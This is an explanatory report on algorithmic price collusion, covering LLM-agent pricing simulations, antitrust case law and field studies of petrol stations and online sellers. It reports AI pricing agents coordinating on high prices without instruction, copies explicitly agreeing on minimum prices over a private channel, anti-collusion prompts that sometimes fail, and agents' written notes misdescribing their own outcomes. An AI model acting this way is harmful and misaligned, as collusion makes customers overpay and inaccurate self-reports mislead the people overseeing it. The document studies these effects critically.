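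When patient pairs of GPT-5-mini agents were instructed to avoid collusion, their price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would want to use the instruction in its current form.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one barely lowered the average price, to 1.78. The pair took more than twice as long to settle as two models of equal size. In the run that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed.

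Prices were lower when a language model faced a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. The pairs never settled, and the lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it continued. Keppo and colleagues argue that the Q-learner can't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. The unfamiliar opponent could also explain the result, since Calvano and colleagues' trained Q-learners coordinated badly even with other Q-learners they hadn't trained against.

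The effect of adding sellers is harder to judge because Keppo and colleagues compare all their prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table uses a separate benchmark for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
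| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest final price) | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price. Four charged 23% more than their competitive price (the paper gives 11%), and five charged at least 15% more (the paper gives 3%). Larger groups still coordinated less well. Two sellers got 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, while four got 42%. Five never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, but their prices stayed above the competitive level.

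### Mixing models from different companies

Firms may also buy their pricing agents from different suppliers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated this in four-seller markets, using the cheapest current models of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. The agents could not communicate, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. Each mix of models had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results below come from the last 50 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

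| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The index averaged 0.31 across the seven mixes of models that Lee tested and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could be due to chance. Which models were selling mattered more than whether they differed. For example, prices rarely settled in markets with two GPT sellers, because those agents kept adjusting towards their rivals' latest prices and the other sellers responded.

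Lee traces much of the pattern to opening prices. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before these two models nearly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. A market that started high could therefore stay high without anyone punishing a price cut. In Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven mixing effects remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the general pattern is better supported than the effect of any one mix.

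In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices up, but the DeepSeek sellers gained more. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, while the profit index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. The Gemini sellers could have responded to the undercutting but mostly left their prices unchanged.

The agents' written notes were a poor guide to prices and profits. DeepSeek agents described their situation as tacit collusion even in runs where prices had fallen close to the competitive level. GPT agents, whose prices often drifted far above the monopoly level, almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

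Copies of a model can coordinate simply because they tend to make the same choice. In a programming task described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic also put three to eight agents with identical costs into a pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

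Anthropic also describes silent price matching as collusion, but doesn't report the price level. Competing sellers with the same costs can match prices, so matching alone doesn't show that customers paid too much.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents choose how much of each of two products to sell, and each product's price falls as its total quantity rises. According to Lee's summary, each of two firms withdrew, without communicating, from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

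Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity, and each of two firms has a unit cost of 40 for its better product and 50 for the other. In the competitive equilibrium, a firm sells about 23 units of its better product and 13 of the other, and earns 722 in total. If each firm sells only its better product, it sells 30 units and earns 900, while the price rises from about 63 to 70. Costs alone would not make either firm withdraw a product here, but they would if the higher cost were 70 or more, so an investigator would need to know the firms' costs before treating such a split as suspicious.

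*Institutional AI* (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. According to Lee, pairs from different suppliers coordinated about as much as pairs of the same model, and a prompt that prohibited collusion did not reduce coordination. One of the models was GPT-5-mini. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, an instruction to avoid collusion had a drastic effect on that model, so an instruction that works in one market may fail in another.

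### From simulations to real markets

GPT-5.2 also set high prices when Fish and colleagues retested the profit prompt in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the profit index about 0.43, well above the competitive level but below what GPT-4 had reached with the same prompt. The newer agents also had a different memory system, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. There is little evidence about the strongest current models, because OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.2, and the studies by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues used small or cheap models.

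Results also depend on how a firm sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found prices ranging from near-monopoly levels to the competitive equilibrium in markets run entirely by language models. Whether agents can see their rivals' prices doesn't predict the outcome by itself. In some of the competitive set-ups, agents could see those prices but received only a summary of past prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, however, hiding a rival's past prices from one seller made the market more competitive.

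The models may also have been trained on papers about the market used to test them. Economists have published many such papers since 2020, usually with the same cost and demand values. Keppo and colleagues changed these values when they checked whether their agent could solve a pricing problem, so that it couldn't rely on memorised ones, but they used the standard values in their main experiments. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, which makes a memorised answer less useful but doesn't hide the kind of market. They also suggest that models may learn to price collusively from public documents about collusion.

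In most of these simulations, costs and demand stay the same, no new seller enters, and no manager reviews the prices. A manager would probably correct an agent that charged 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, but not one whose high price was profitable. Companies including Delta and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that such systems are too recent to have produced much public data.

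## What do courts accept as proof of an agreement?

Competitors who keep their prices high break the main American and European competition laws only if a court finds that they acted together. Judges worked out what "acting together" means long before software could set prices.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts read the three nouns together as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated the standard descriptions of an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (August 2025), a case about the same software, the Ninth Circuit restated the Supreme Court's view that an agreement can be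 tacit or express.

Plaintiffs who prove that competitors agreed on prices have nearly won, so defendants in price-fixing cases put much of their effort into denying that there was an agreement. Such agreements are illegal per se, which means defendants can't argue that their prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other restraints of trade by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

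Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations, and "concerted practices". In a 1972 case about dye makers, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In a 1975 case about sugar, the court added that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do and to what it expects them to do, but may not contact them, directly or indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. This seems to exclude two shops that both hold their price at 6 without any such contact.

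### Why parallel pricing is lawful

The leading American case on parallel conduct, *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), concerned access to films rather than prices. The owner of a new cinema in a Baltimore suburb asked the major film distributors for first-run films, and all of them refused. Each had its own reason to prefer the downtown cinemas, which drew larger audiences. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand, saying it had never held that parallel behaviour conclusively proves an agreement.

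In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarette makers, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as a process in which a few firms recognise their shared interest and in effect share monopoly power. It said this process is "not in itself unlawful". The court also doubted that tacit collusion works very well, because firms that can't talk to each other have to rely on ambiguous signals.

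In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company, as a former monopolist, had reason enough to stay in its own territory without an agreement. Plaintiffs must now allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand the defendants' documents. One example the court gave was a complex and unprecedented change in pricing that several competitors make at the same time for no other discernible reason.

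The *Text Messaging* litigation concerned four carriers with about 90% of the American market. They had replaced their varied prices with a uniform structure and then raised prices by a third, although costs were falling. In 2010 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead. In 2015, after the plaintiffs had searched the carriers' files, the same court ruled for the carriers. The plaintiffs had found an email in which a T-Mobile manager called the price increases "collusive", but no good evidence that the carriers had agreed on them.

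A complaint needs only to make an agreement plausible, but at summary judgment the evidence must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. When a court is said to have "allowed" an algorithmic pricing case, the plaintiffs may have met only the first standard.

European judges were at least as demanding in *Wood Pulp* (1993). The European Commission had fined dozens of pulp producers that announced their prices each quarter, often within days of one another and at the same level. The Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if there is no other plausible explanation. Economic experts appointed by the Court found that the market's structure could explain the prices. The Court also held that the announcements themselves were not an infringement. Paper makers wanted them early because pulp was a large part of their costs, and a producer that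 announced a price still could not be sure what its rivals would do.

### Plus factors

American plaintiffs who have no recording or confession must show more than parallel conduct, and courts call the additional evidence "plus factors". The Third Circuit recognises at least three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy.

Motive is the weakest evidence of an agreement, since almost any group of sellers would earn more as a cartel. Conduct against self-interest is conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the big cigarette makers had raised their list prices to the same level in 1931, during the Depression, while the cost of tobacco leaf was falling. A firm that expected its rivals to keep their prices down would have expected to lose customers by raising its own.

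Traditional evidence of an agreement usually consists of meetings and phone calls, but courts have accepted less. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each copy listed all eight addressees. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter and that the plan could work only if all of them took part.

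The Third Circuit has acknowledged that in a market with few sellers, the first two factors may "largely restate" the fact that the sellers depend on each other. A shop that expects its rival to match a price cut has a reason not to cut, whether or not the two have an agreement. Courts therefore have to rely mainly on the third kind of evidence.

The second factor is even less reliable for learning agents, because an agent that explores will often act against its immediate interest. In the toy market from the first section, a shop that tries a price of 6 while its rival charges 4 gives up profit that day. If a human manager did this, a judge might take it for an invitation, but a Q-learner can have chosen the price at random. *Twombly*'s example has a similar problem, because Cho and Williams' sellers sometimes raise prices together with no change in costs and no agreement.

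### Should the law require communication?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1962 that silent coordination was lawful. He reasoned that a seller with few rivals acts rationally when it allows for their reactions, so a court that outlawed this would be ordering it to behave irrationally. Turner still thought the resulting prices were harmful, but he thought the remedy was to change the structure of the industry, if necessary by breaking up firms.

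Richard Posner replied in 1969 that silent coordination is a choice. A seller that raises its price makes a kind of offer, and a rival accepts by raising its own, much as people can form a contract by their conduct. Either could instead cut its price and take the other's customers. The prospect of paying damages would therefore affect their decisions just as it affects those of members of an ordinary cartel.

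Louis Kaplow, in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), criticised the rule requiring communication because it catches cartels that struggle to coordinate but misses firms that can do so without talking. Firms have the least need to talk where there are few of them and coordination is easy, and coordination is also likely to do the most harm in those markets. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners fit this argument, since pairs coordinated better than groups of four.

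Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, raised the practical objection in *Clamp-All v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988). He agreed that such pricing is undesirable, but he saw no order that a court could enforce against it, because the order would have to tell a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

In the toy market, such an order has an exact meaning. Each shop must charge the best response to its rival's current price, which would bring both prices down from 6 to about 4. But to check whether a shop was obeying, a judge would need to know the demand curve. In a real market, the shop has only a rough idea of that curve, and the judge hardly knows it at all.

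Posner seems to have come to agree with much of this. In his 2015 *Text Messaging* opinion, he argued that if sellers were forbidden to coordinate silently, they could not tell which prices were lawful, and courts would end up regulating prices as they once did for public utilities.

Software weakens Breyer's objection but doesn't remove it. A manager can't obey a judge's order to stop thinking about how a rival will react, but an engineer can delete the rival's price from a program's inputs, and an inspector can check that it is gone. Deleting it might not lower prices, however. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, sellers never saw each other's prices, yet they still charged far more than the competitive price when demand was steady.

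### Fares and bids that carried messages

If an agreement requires communication, a court must decide what counts as communication. In two American cases from the 1990s, prosecutors took the view that prices and bids can count.

The large US airlines filed their fares with a shared clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which passed them on to travel agents and to the other airlines. Fares could have future start dates, so an airline could file an increase to begin in two weeks, see whether its rivals filed the same one, and withdraw it before any passenger had paid it. Fares also carried footnote codes, which could link one route to another. For example, if airline A offered a discount on a route that mattered to airline B, B could respond with a discount on one of A's best routes and give both fares the same code. A would withdraw its discount, and B would then withdraw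 its own.

The Justice Department sued the company and eight airlines in 1992, arguing that these filings were a negotiation. The defendants settled, the last of them in 1994, and accepted limits on announcing fares in advance. An important difference from *Wood Pulp* was that paper makers used the pulp producers' announcements to plan, whereas passengers had little use for a fare that nobody could yet buy and that the airline might withdraw.

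Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes another case involving the clearing house. In this proposed class action, two ticket buyers allege that Delta, United, American and others share proprietary dynamic pricing information through a revamped version of its data hub.

The coded bids came from the US government's auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, which Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz analysed in *Collusive Bidding* (2000). Many licences were on sale at once, and every bidder could see every bid. The phone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378, which covered Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 to outbid McLeod on two licences in Iowa, where it had shown no interest before. The last three digits of both bids matched the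 number of the Rochester licence. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester and won back the Iowa licences with higher bids, so US West did not have to pay for the licences it had bid on as a threat.

Cramton and Schwartz found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used codes or retaliated in this way. Those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it. In 1998 the Justice Department brought cases against three other companies over coded bids, and all three settled.

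Like the radios' deliberate collisions, the last three digits of US West's bids and the airlines' footnote codes serve little purpose unless somebody decodes them. But both episodes have limited value as legal precedent. They ended in settlements, so no court ruled that such signals amount to an agreement. In both, people chose the codes. If two learning agents came to use their prices in the same way, the records might look similar, but a prosecutor could not point to anyone who meant anything by the prices.

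### One hotel program, two appeals

Two groups of hotel guests have sued over a family of programs called Rainmaker, which the software company Cendyn bought in 2019. A hotel continuously feeds its room rates and bookings to the main program, which recommends rates at least once a day. The hotel can let the program post those rates automatically. Staff need special permission to override a recommendation. In both cases the plaintiffs cited Cendyn's own figure that clients accept the recommendations 90% of the time.

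Plaintiffs in such cases usually try to prove a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. The software company is the hub, and its contracts with the hotels are the spokes. The plaintiffs must also show a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels.

In *Gibson*, the Las Vegas case, the plaintiffs lost that argument in the trial court and abandoned it on appeal. They argued instead that the separate software licences had together raised room rates. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a licence obliged the hotel to pay and Cendyn to provide the software but didn't stop any hotel from competing for guests. The judges compared the software to a market-research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. All of the hotels might start selling late check-out, but each would still want the others' customers. It also wouldn't matter if every hotel knew that its rivals used the program, since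 consciously parallel conduct is lawful.

The court said in a footnote that its analysis "might change" if the software had shared each hotel's confidential information among the licensees. It noted in another footnote that hotels could break the law by agreeing to follow nonbinding recommendations.

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal of the Atlantic City plaintiffs' hub-and-spoke claim. The trial judge had dismissed it for three main reasons: the hotels had adopted the software over a 14-year period, they kept the final say over their rates, and the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the software pooled the hotels' data.

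The appeals judges thought the staggered adoption mattered little, because the plaintiffs were complaining about how the hotels used the program from 2018 on, when all of them had it. They added that such software adapts as it receives new data, so collusion could begin years after a hotel signed up. Having the final say over prices doesn't rule out price fixing, because competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they sometimes depart from them later. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cendyn allowed overrides only in "extreme circumstances" and scored hotels on how often they used them.

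The court relied on state gaming records for evidence of parallel conduct. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court acknowledged in a footnote that one defendant, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and didn't follow the pattern.

The plus factors were the standard ones. The hotels had a motive, because they had struggled since the 2008 recession. They also seemed to act against their own interest. A casino hotel earns money from its guests' gambling as well as their rooms, so it has an extra reason to cut its rates when rooms are empty. There was also some more traditional evidence. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company had allegedly led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price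 wars.

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | separate licences raised rates | hotels agreed among themselves |
| Program uses rivals' private data | not alleged | alleged |
| 90% acceptance | trust or convenience could explain it | supports an inference of agreement |
| Higher rates, emptier rooms | consistent with seeking profit | against each hotel's interest |
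| Result | dismissal upheld | case revived |

*Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter's comparison of the two rulings, argues that they are largely reconcilable because the plaintiffs alleged different facts. That is right about the first two rows of the table but less convincing about the next two, where the judges drew different conclusions from much the same facts. They differed partly because the Ninth Circuit had to assume that the hotels had no agreement, so it looked for innocent explanations.

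The Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut their rates. Yet a little earlier it had described one: sellers in a concentrated market hesitate to undercut because their rivals will notice and do the same. Income from gambling makes a rate cut more attractive, but the cut still brings in few extra guests if every hotel on the boardwalk matches it. The simulations in earlier sections suggest further explanations, including programs that overestimate what a high price earns. These explanations make the hotels' prices alone weaker evidence than the court suggests, though they don't show that the hotels are innocent. The case therefore depends largely on the data.

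### What pooled data adds

Suppose two hotels have 200 rooms each. For next Saturday, hotel A has sold 120 and hotel B 190. If A knows only its own bookings and B's advertised rate, it may well cut its price to fill its 80 empty rooms. A program with both hotels' bookings can work out that B is nearly full and that late customers will have to come to A anyway, and tell A to hold its rate.

Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but courts treat it as a "facilitating practice", which makes coordination easier and helps to support an inference of agreement. Pooling data like this can also be conduct against self-interest that mere caution doesn't explain, because a hotel that was really competing would rarely let a rival benefit from its current bookings unless it expected the same in return. The Third Circuit found the rim in this pooled data. By the plaintiffs' account, each hotel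 knew that its recommended rate drew on everyone's private figures, and knew that the others knew it too. That shared knowledge is similar to what the letter with eight names on it created in *Interstate Circuit*.

The court illustrated the point with a question from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob is not allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably is not either. By the same reasoning, petrol stations that each use a copy of the same spreadsheet have not conspired, because no information passes between them.

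Better information doesn't always favour a cartel. In a footnote, the court cites a 2019 paper by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts increase the temptation to undercut when customers are likely to pay high prices. How Rainmaker uses the data is also unproven. The trial judge had found no allegation of pooling in the complaint, but the appeals judges found several paragraphs alleging it. They refused to make the plaintiffs explain a secret program before they'd had a chance to inspect it.

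Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive dismissal only if plaintiffs allege that confidential data was pooled. Trial courts had already split over similar software. Arnold & Porter lists two rulings that let cases against the rental-software companies RealPage and Yardi proceed, and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed a case against Amadeus, which sells software to hotels.

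The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* on 20 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026), three months before the Third Circuit ruled in the Atlantic City case. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the two cases together could bring the question back to the Supreme Court. The Atlantic City case has returned to the trial court, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026), and news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no petition to the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs have only survived a motion to dismiss, as the *Text Messaging* plaintiffs had in 2010.

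### Programs with no vendor in common

Both groups of hotel guests could name a company that received the competitors' data and sent each of them a price. The nearest EU case, *Eturas* (2016), also involved an intermediary. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told the agencies using it that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it or had other evidence to the contrary, such as regularly giving bigger discounts.

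Harrington's two bookshops have no such company between them. An American plaintiff could show parallel prices, a motive, and perhaps some days when a program raised its price at a loss. But the managers received no invitation that they could have accepted, and there is no pool of private data. Harrington concludes that collusion of this kind is lawful under current American case law. In Europe, a case that relies on parallel conduct alone fails if there is another plausible explanation for the prices, and separate learning would be one.

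Obtaining the programs would not necessarily strengthen a plaintiff's case. A Q-learner's table of estimates contains nothing that resembles a commitment to a common scheme. Language-model agents write down their reasons, but Lee found those notes a poor guide to prices. Even a note about collusion would be like the T-Mobile manager's email, which didn't prove an agreement.

Rivals that build their agents on the same supplier's model fall in between. As long as each agent has access only to its own firm's private records, the rivals resemble the petrol stations with identical spreadsheets. If the supplier retrained the model on all its customers' sales records, plaintiffs could argue that it had pooled those records. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it independently gives an outside company binding control of its prices. The hotels had kept a person who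 could override the program, but a firm that buys an autonomous pricing agent might not keep one.

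## What can market data show?

The guests suing the Atlantic City hotels used state records to show that room rates rose while occupancy fell. Figures like these can make an agreement plausible, but they can't show whether pricing software caused the rise, because the hotels' costs and customers were changing too. To isolate the effect of software, researchers compare sellers that adopted it with similar sellers that didn't. Few have managed this so far. The CMA names two field studies in its 2026 review, one of German petrol stations and one of online sellers.

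### Petrol stations that changed how they priced

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public database in real time. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but the database doesn't record which stations use it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore used changes in how each station set prices to infer which had adopted the software.

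Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, describe the method in a summary with the same title. They used four markers: how many times a day a station changes its price, how quickly it reacts to a competitor's change, how strongly its prices respond to crude oil prices, and how strongly they respond to local weather. For each marker, they looked for the week in which the station's behaviour changed most.

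Suppose a station changed its price about five times a day until June 2017 and about nine times a day after that. Separate averages for before and after June fit this record much better than a single average. The F-statistic measures this improvement, and the week with the highest value is the most likely break. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the most likely breaks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified.

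Every record has a week with the highest F-statistic, even if nothing changed, so some stations could qualify by chance. But chance matches would be spread over the whole period, whereas most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when vendors began promoting the software widely.

Adopters may also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. An ambitious manager, for example, might buy the software but would have earned higher margins even without it. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office can subsidise software for all its stations, whoever manages them. The method works only if head offices didn't at the same time change anything else that affected margins.

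The published study found that adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. A change of policy at head office would probably also have raised those stations' margins.

Sources differ on the share of stations that count as adopters. An early draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three markers and counted about 30% of stations as adopters. MSI's announcement of a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives a different figure.

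| Account | Rise in margins, all adopters | Rise in small markets where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, 2021 draft | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, on the accepted version | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| MSI, July 2024 | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

The figures in the middle row come from the version the journal accepted, so they are better to quote than the draft's. The draft reports no statistically significant change for monopoly stations, which agrees with the published finding.

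### Learning, matching or a shared supplier

Higher margins don't show that the programs learned to collude. Assad and colleagues looked for signs of such learning in markets where every station had adopted the programs. Stations there became more likely to cut prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs needed time to learn.

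If so, they learned much faster than the Q-learners in the simulations. According to *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026), German stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day by early 2026. At 20 changes a day, a station makes 7,300 changes a year, less than 1% of the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed on average. Commercial programs may be faster because vendors first train them on past prices and sales. The delay could also have other causes, such as managers being slow to trust the software.

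A simple rule could produce the immediate price cuts without any learning. Brown and MacKay's model shows that instant matching can keep prices up, and Shell had already introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. The study also measured how often stations responded to cuts, but not whether they lowered their prices by more than their best response. The evidence is therefore consistent with either punishment or a fixed rule that a programmer wrote.

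Competing stations may have used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov couldn't observe which program each station had bought, and they recommend that competition authorities take a census. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, the supplier might have designed its program to take account of this, or pooled the stations' data. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study.

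Margins can also move for reasons unrelated to software. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) reports that German petrol margins rose by six cents a litre after a new pricing rule took effect on 1 April 2026, nearly twice the 3.2-cent increase that the 2021 draft found in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The comparison with monopoly stations makes a nationwide cause like this unlikely for the 2017 rise. The German study of pricing software is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but much weaker evidence of how it did so.

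### Online sellers that reset their prices

*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) studied online merchants that started using repricing tools, which adjust a seller's price when its rivals change theirs. At first the tools made markets more competitive. Merchants cut their prices by about 17% when they adopted one, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

The companies that sell these tools then developed "resetting" strategies. Suppose two shops in the toy market from the first section each run a program that undercuts the other by 0.10. Their prices fall together, which hurts both. If one program raises its price back to 6 each night, the other follows its rule and moves up to 5.90, and the undercutting starts again. In Musolff's data, when a merchant adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices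 and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

The resulting price cycles look like Edgeworth cycles, but Musolff found that a different model fits the data better. In that model, firms choose pricing strategies and have software carry them out, and the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Cycling was fairly rare in the data, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

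People wrote these resetting rules. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) describes a commercial tool with a "sleep mode" that can return prices to a preset maximum overnight, to end a price war with programs that undercut. The price increases Musolff found are therefore evidence about programmed strategies and don't show that a program would discover resetting by itself.

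The two effects could also offset each other, so the choice of starting date matters a great deal. If a market's price fell by 9.67% and then rose by 11.4%, it would end up less than 1% above where it started. Comparing prices before any software with prices after the resetting began would show almost no change, even though the resetting had ended a period of lower prices. This is only an illustration, because Musolff estimated the two effects in different markets.

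Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, found signs in Amazon data that prices may be lower where algorithms set both prices and advertising bids. Advertising is part of a seller's cost per sale, so if agents all learn to bid less for it, they can charge less and still earn more. The platform would then lose advertising income, while customers might gain from the coordination.

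Even when researchers know that a firm has pricing software, they often can't tell how much control the software has over prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes a large e-commerce firm where algorithms set prices unless a person overrides them, and hotel software that only recommends prices. In its laboratory experiment, letting people choose whether to adopt an algorithm and whether to override it greatly reduced the algorithm's potential to raise prices, and sometimes reversed it. A field study that compares adopters with non-adopters averages over these differences in control.

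Rental housing data are even harder to interpret. Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 study of rents is one of the field studies that link pricing algorithms to higher prices or coordination. But the US Justice Department alleges that RealPage's rental software let landlords share confidential information. If it did, higher rents would be weak evidence about independent learners, which can't share information this way.

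### What a screen picks up

A competition authority can screen markets for behaviour worth investigating, since it can't run a study like these for every market. A screen is a statistical test on market data, usually based on the level of prices, how much they vary and how closely they move together. The CMA says it is screening for algorithmic collusion and uses the results alongside legal and economic analysis.

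A high price is the most obvious sign of coordination, but the screen has to compare it with the competitive price. In the toy market, two shops with no costs would charge 4 if they competed, so a price of 6 looks like a cartel's. But if each unit costs the shops 3, the competitive price is 6. A shortage of capacity can also raise the competitive price, as it probably did in the electricity markets that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested.

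Prices that barely move are suspicious because a cartel tends to pass on less of a change in cost. Suppose the cost of a unit in the toy market moves between 0 and 1.50 for both shops. Competing shops would move their prices between 4 and 5, while a single owner would move them only between 6 and 6.75. But slightly steadier costs would make competitive prices move just as little. Long-term contracts and the trouble of changing price labels also keep prices steady.

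A variance screen, which looks for steady prices, can also miss coordinated learners. About a third of Calvano and colleagues' pairs of Q-learners settled into price cycles rather than constant prices. German petrol prices went through seven or eight cycles a day before the 2026 reform, according to *Predictable Prices Higher Margins*, so the screen would have found nothing there, whether or not stations were coordinating.

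Prices that move together are the weakest sign of coordination, since competitors usually face many of the same conditions. In the example with changing costs, the two shops' prices are perfectly correlated even when they compete. Demand can have the same effect. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week, when business travellers come. An investigator can subtract the effects of measured costs and demand and then check whether the remaining price movements are correlated. But this removes only the shared causes that were measured. If a trade fair is missing from the data, the price rises it causes would still look like coordination.

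Shared software is another common cause. Two firms that build their agents on the same model may price alike because the model tends to make the same choice in the same situation. Neither firm has agreed to anything, but customers may still pay more, as Hansen and colleagues showed in simulations.

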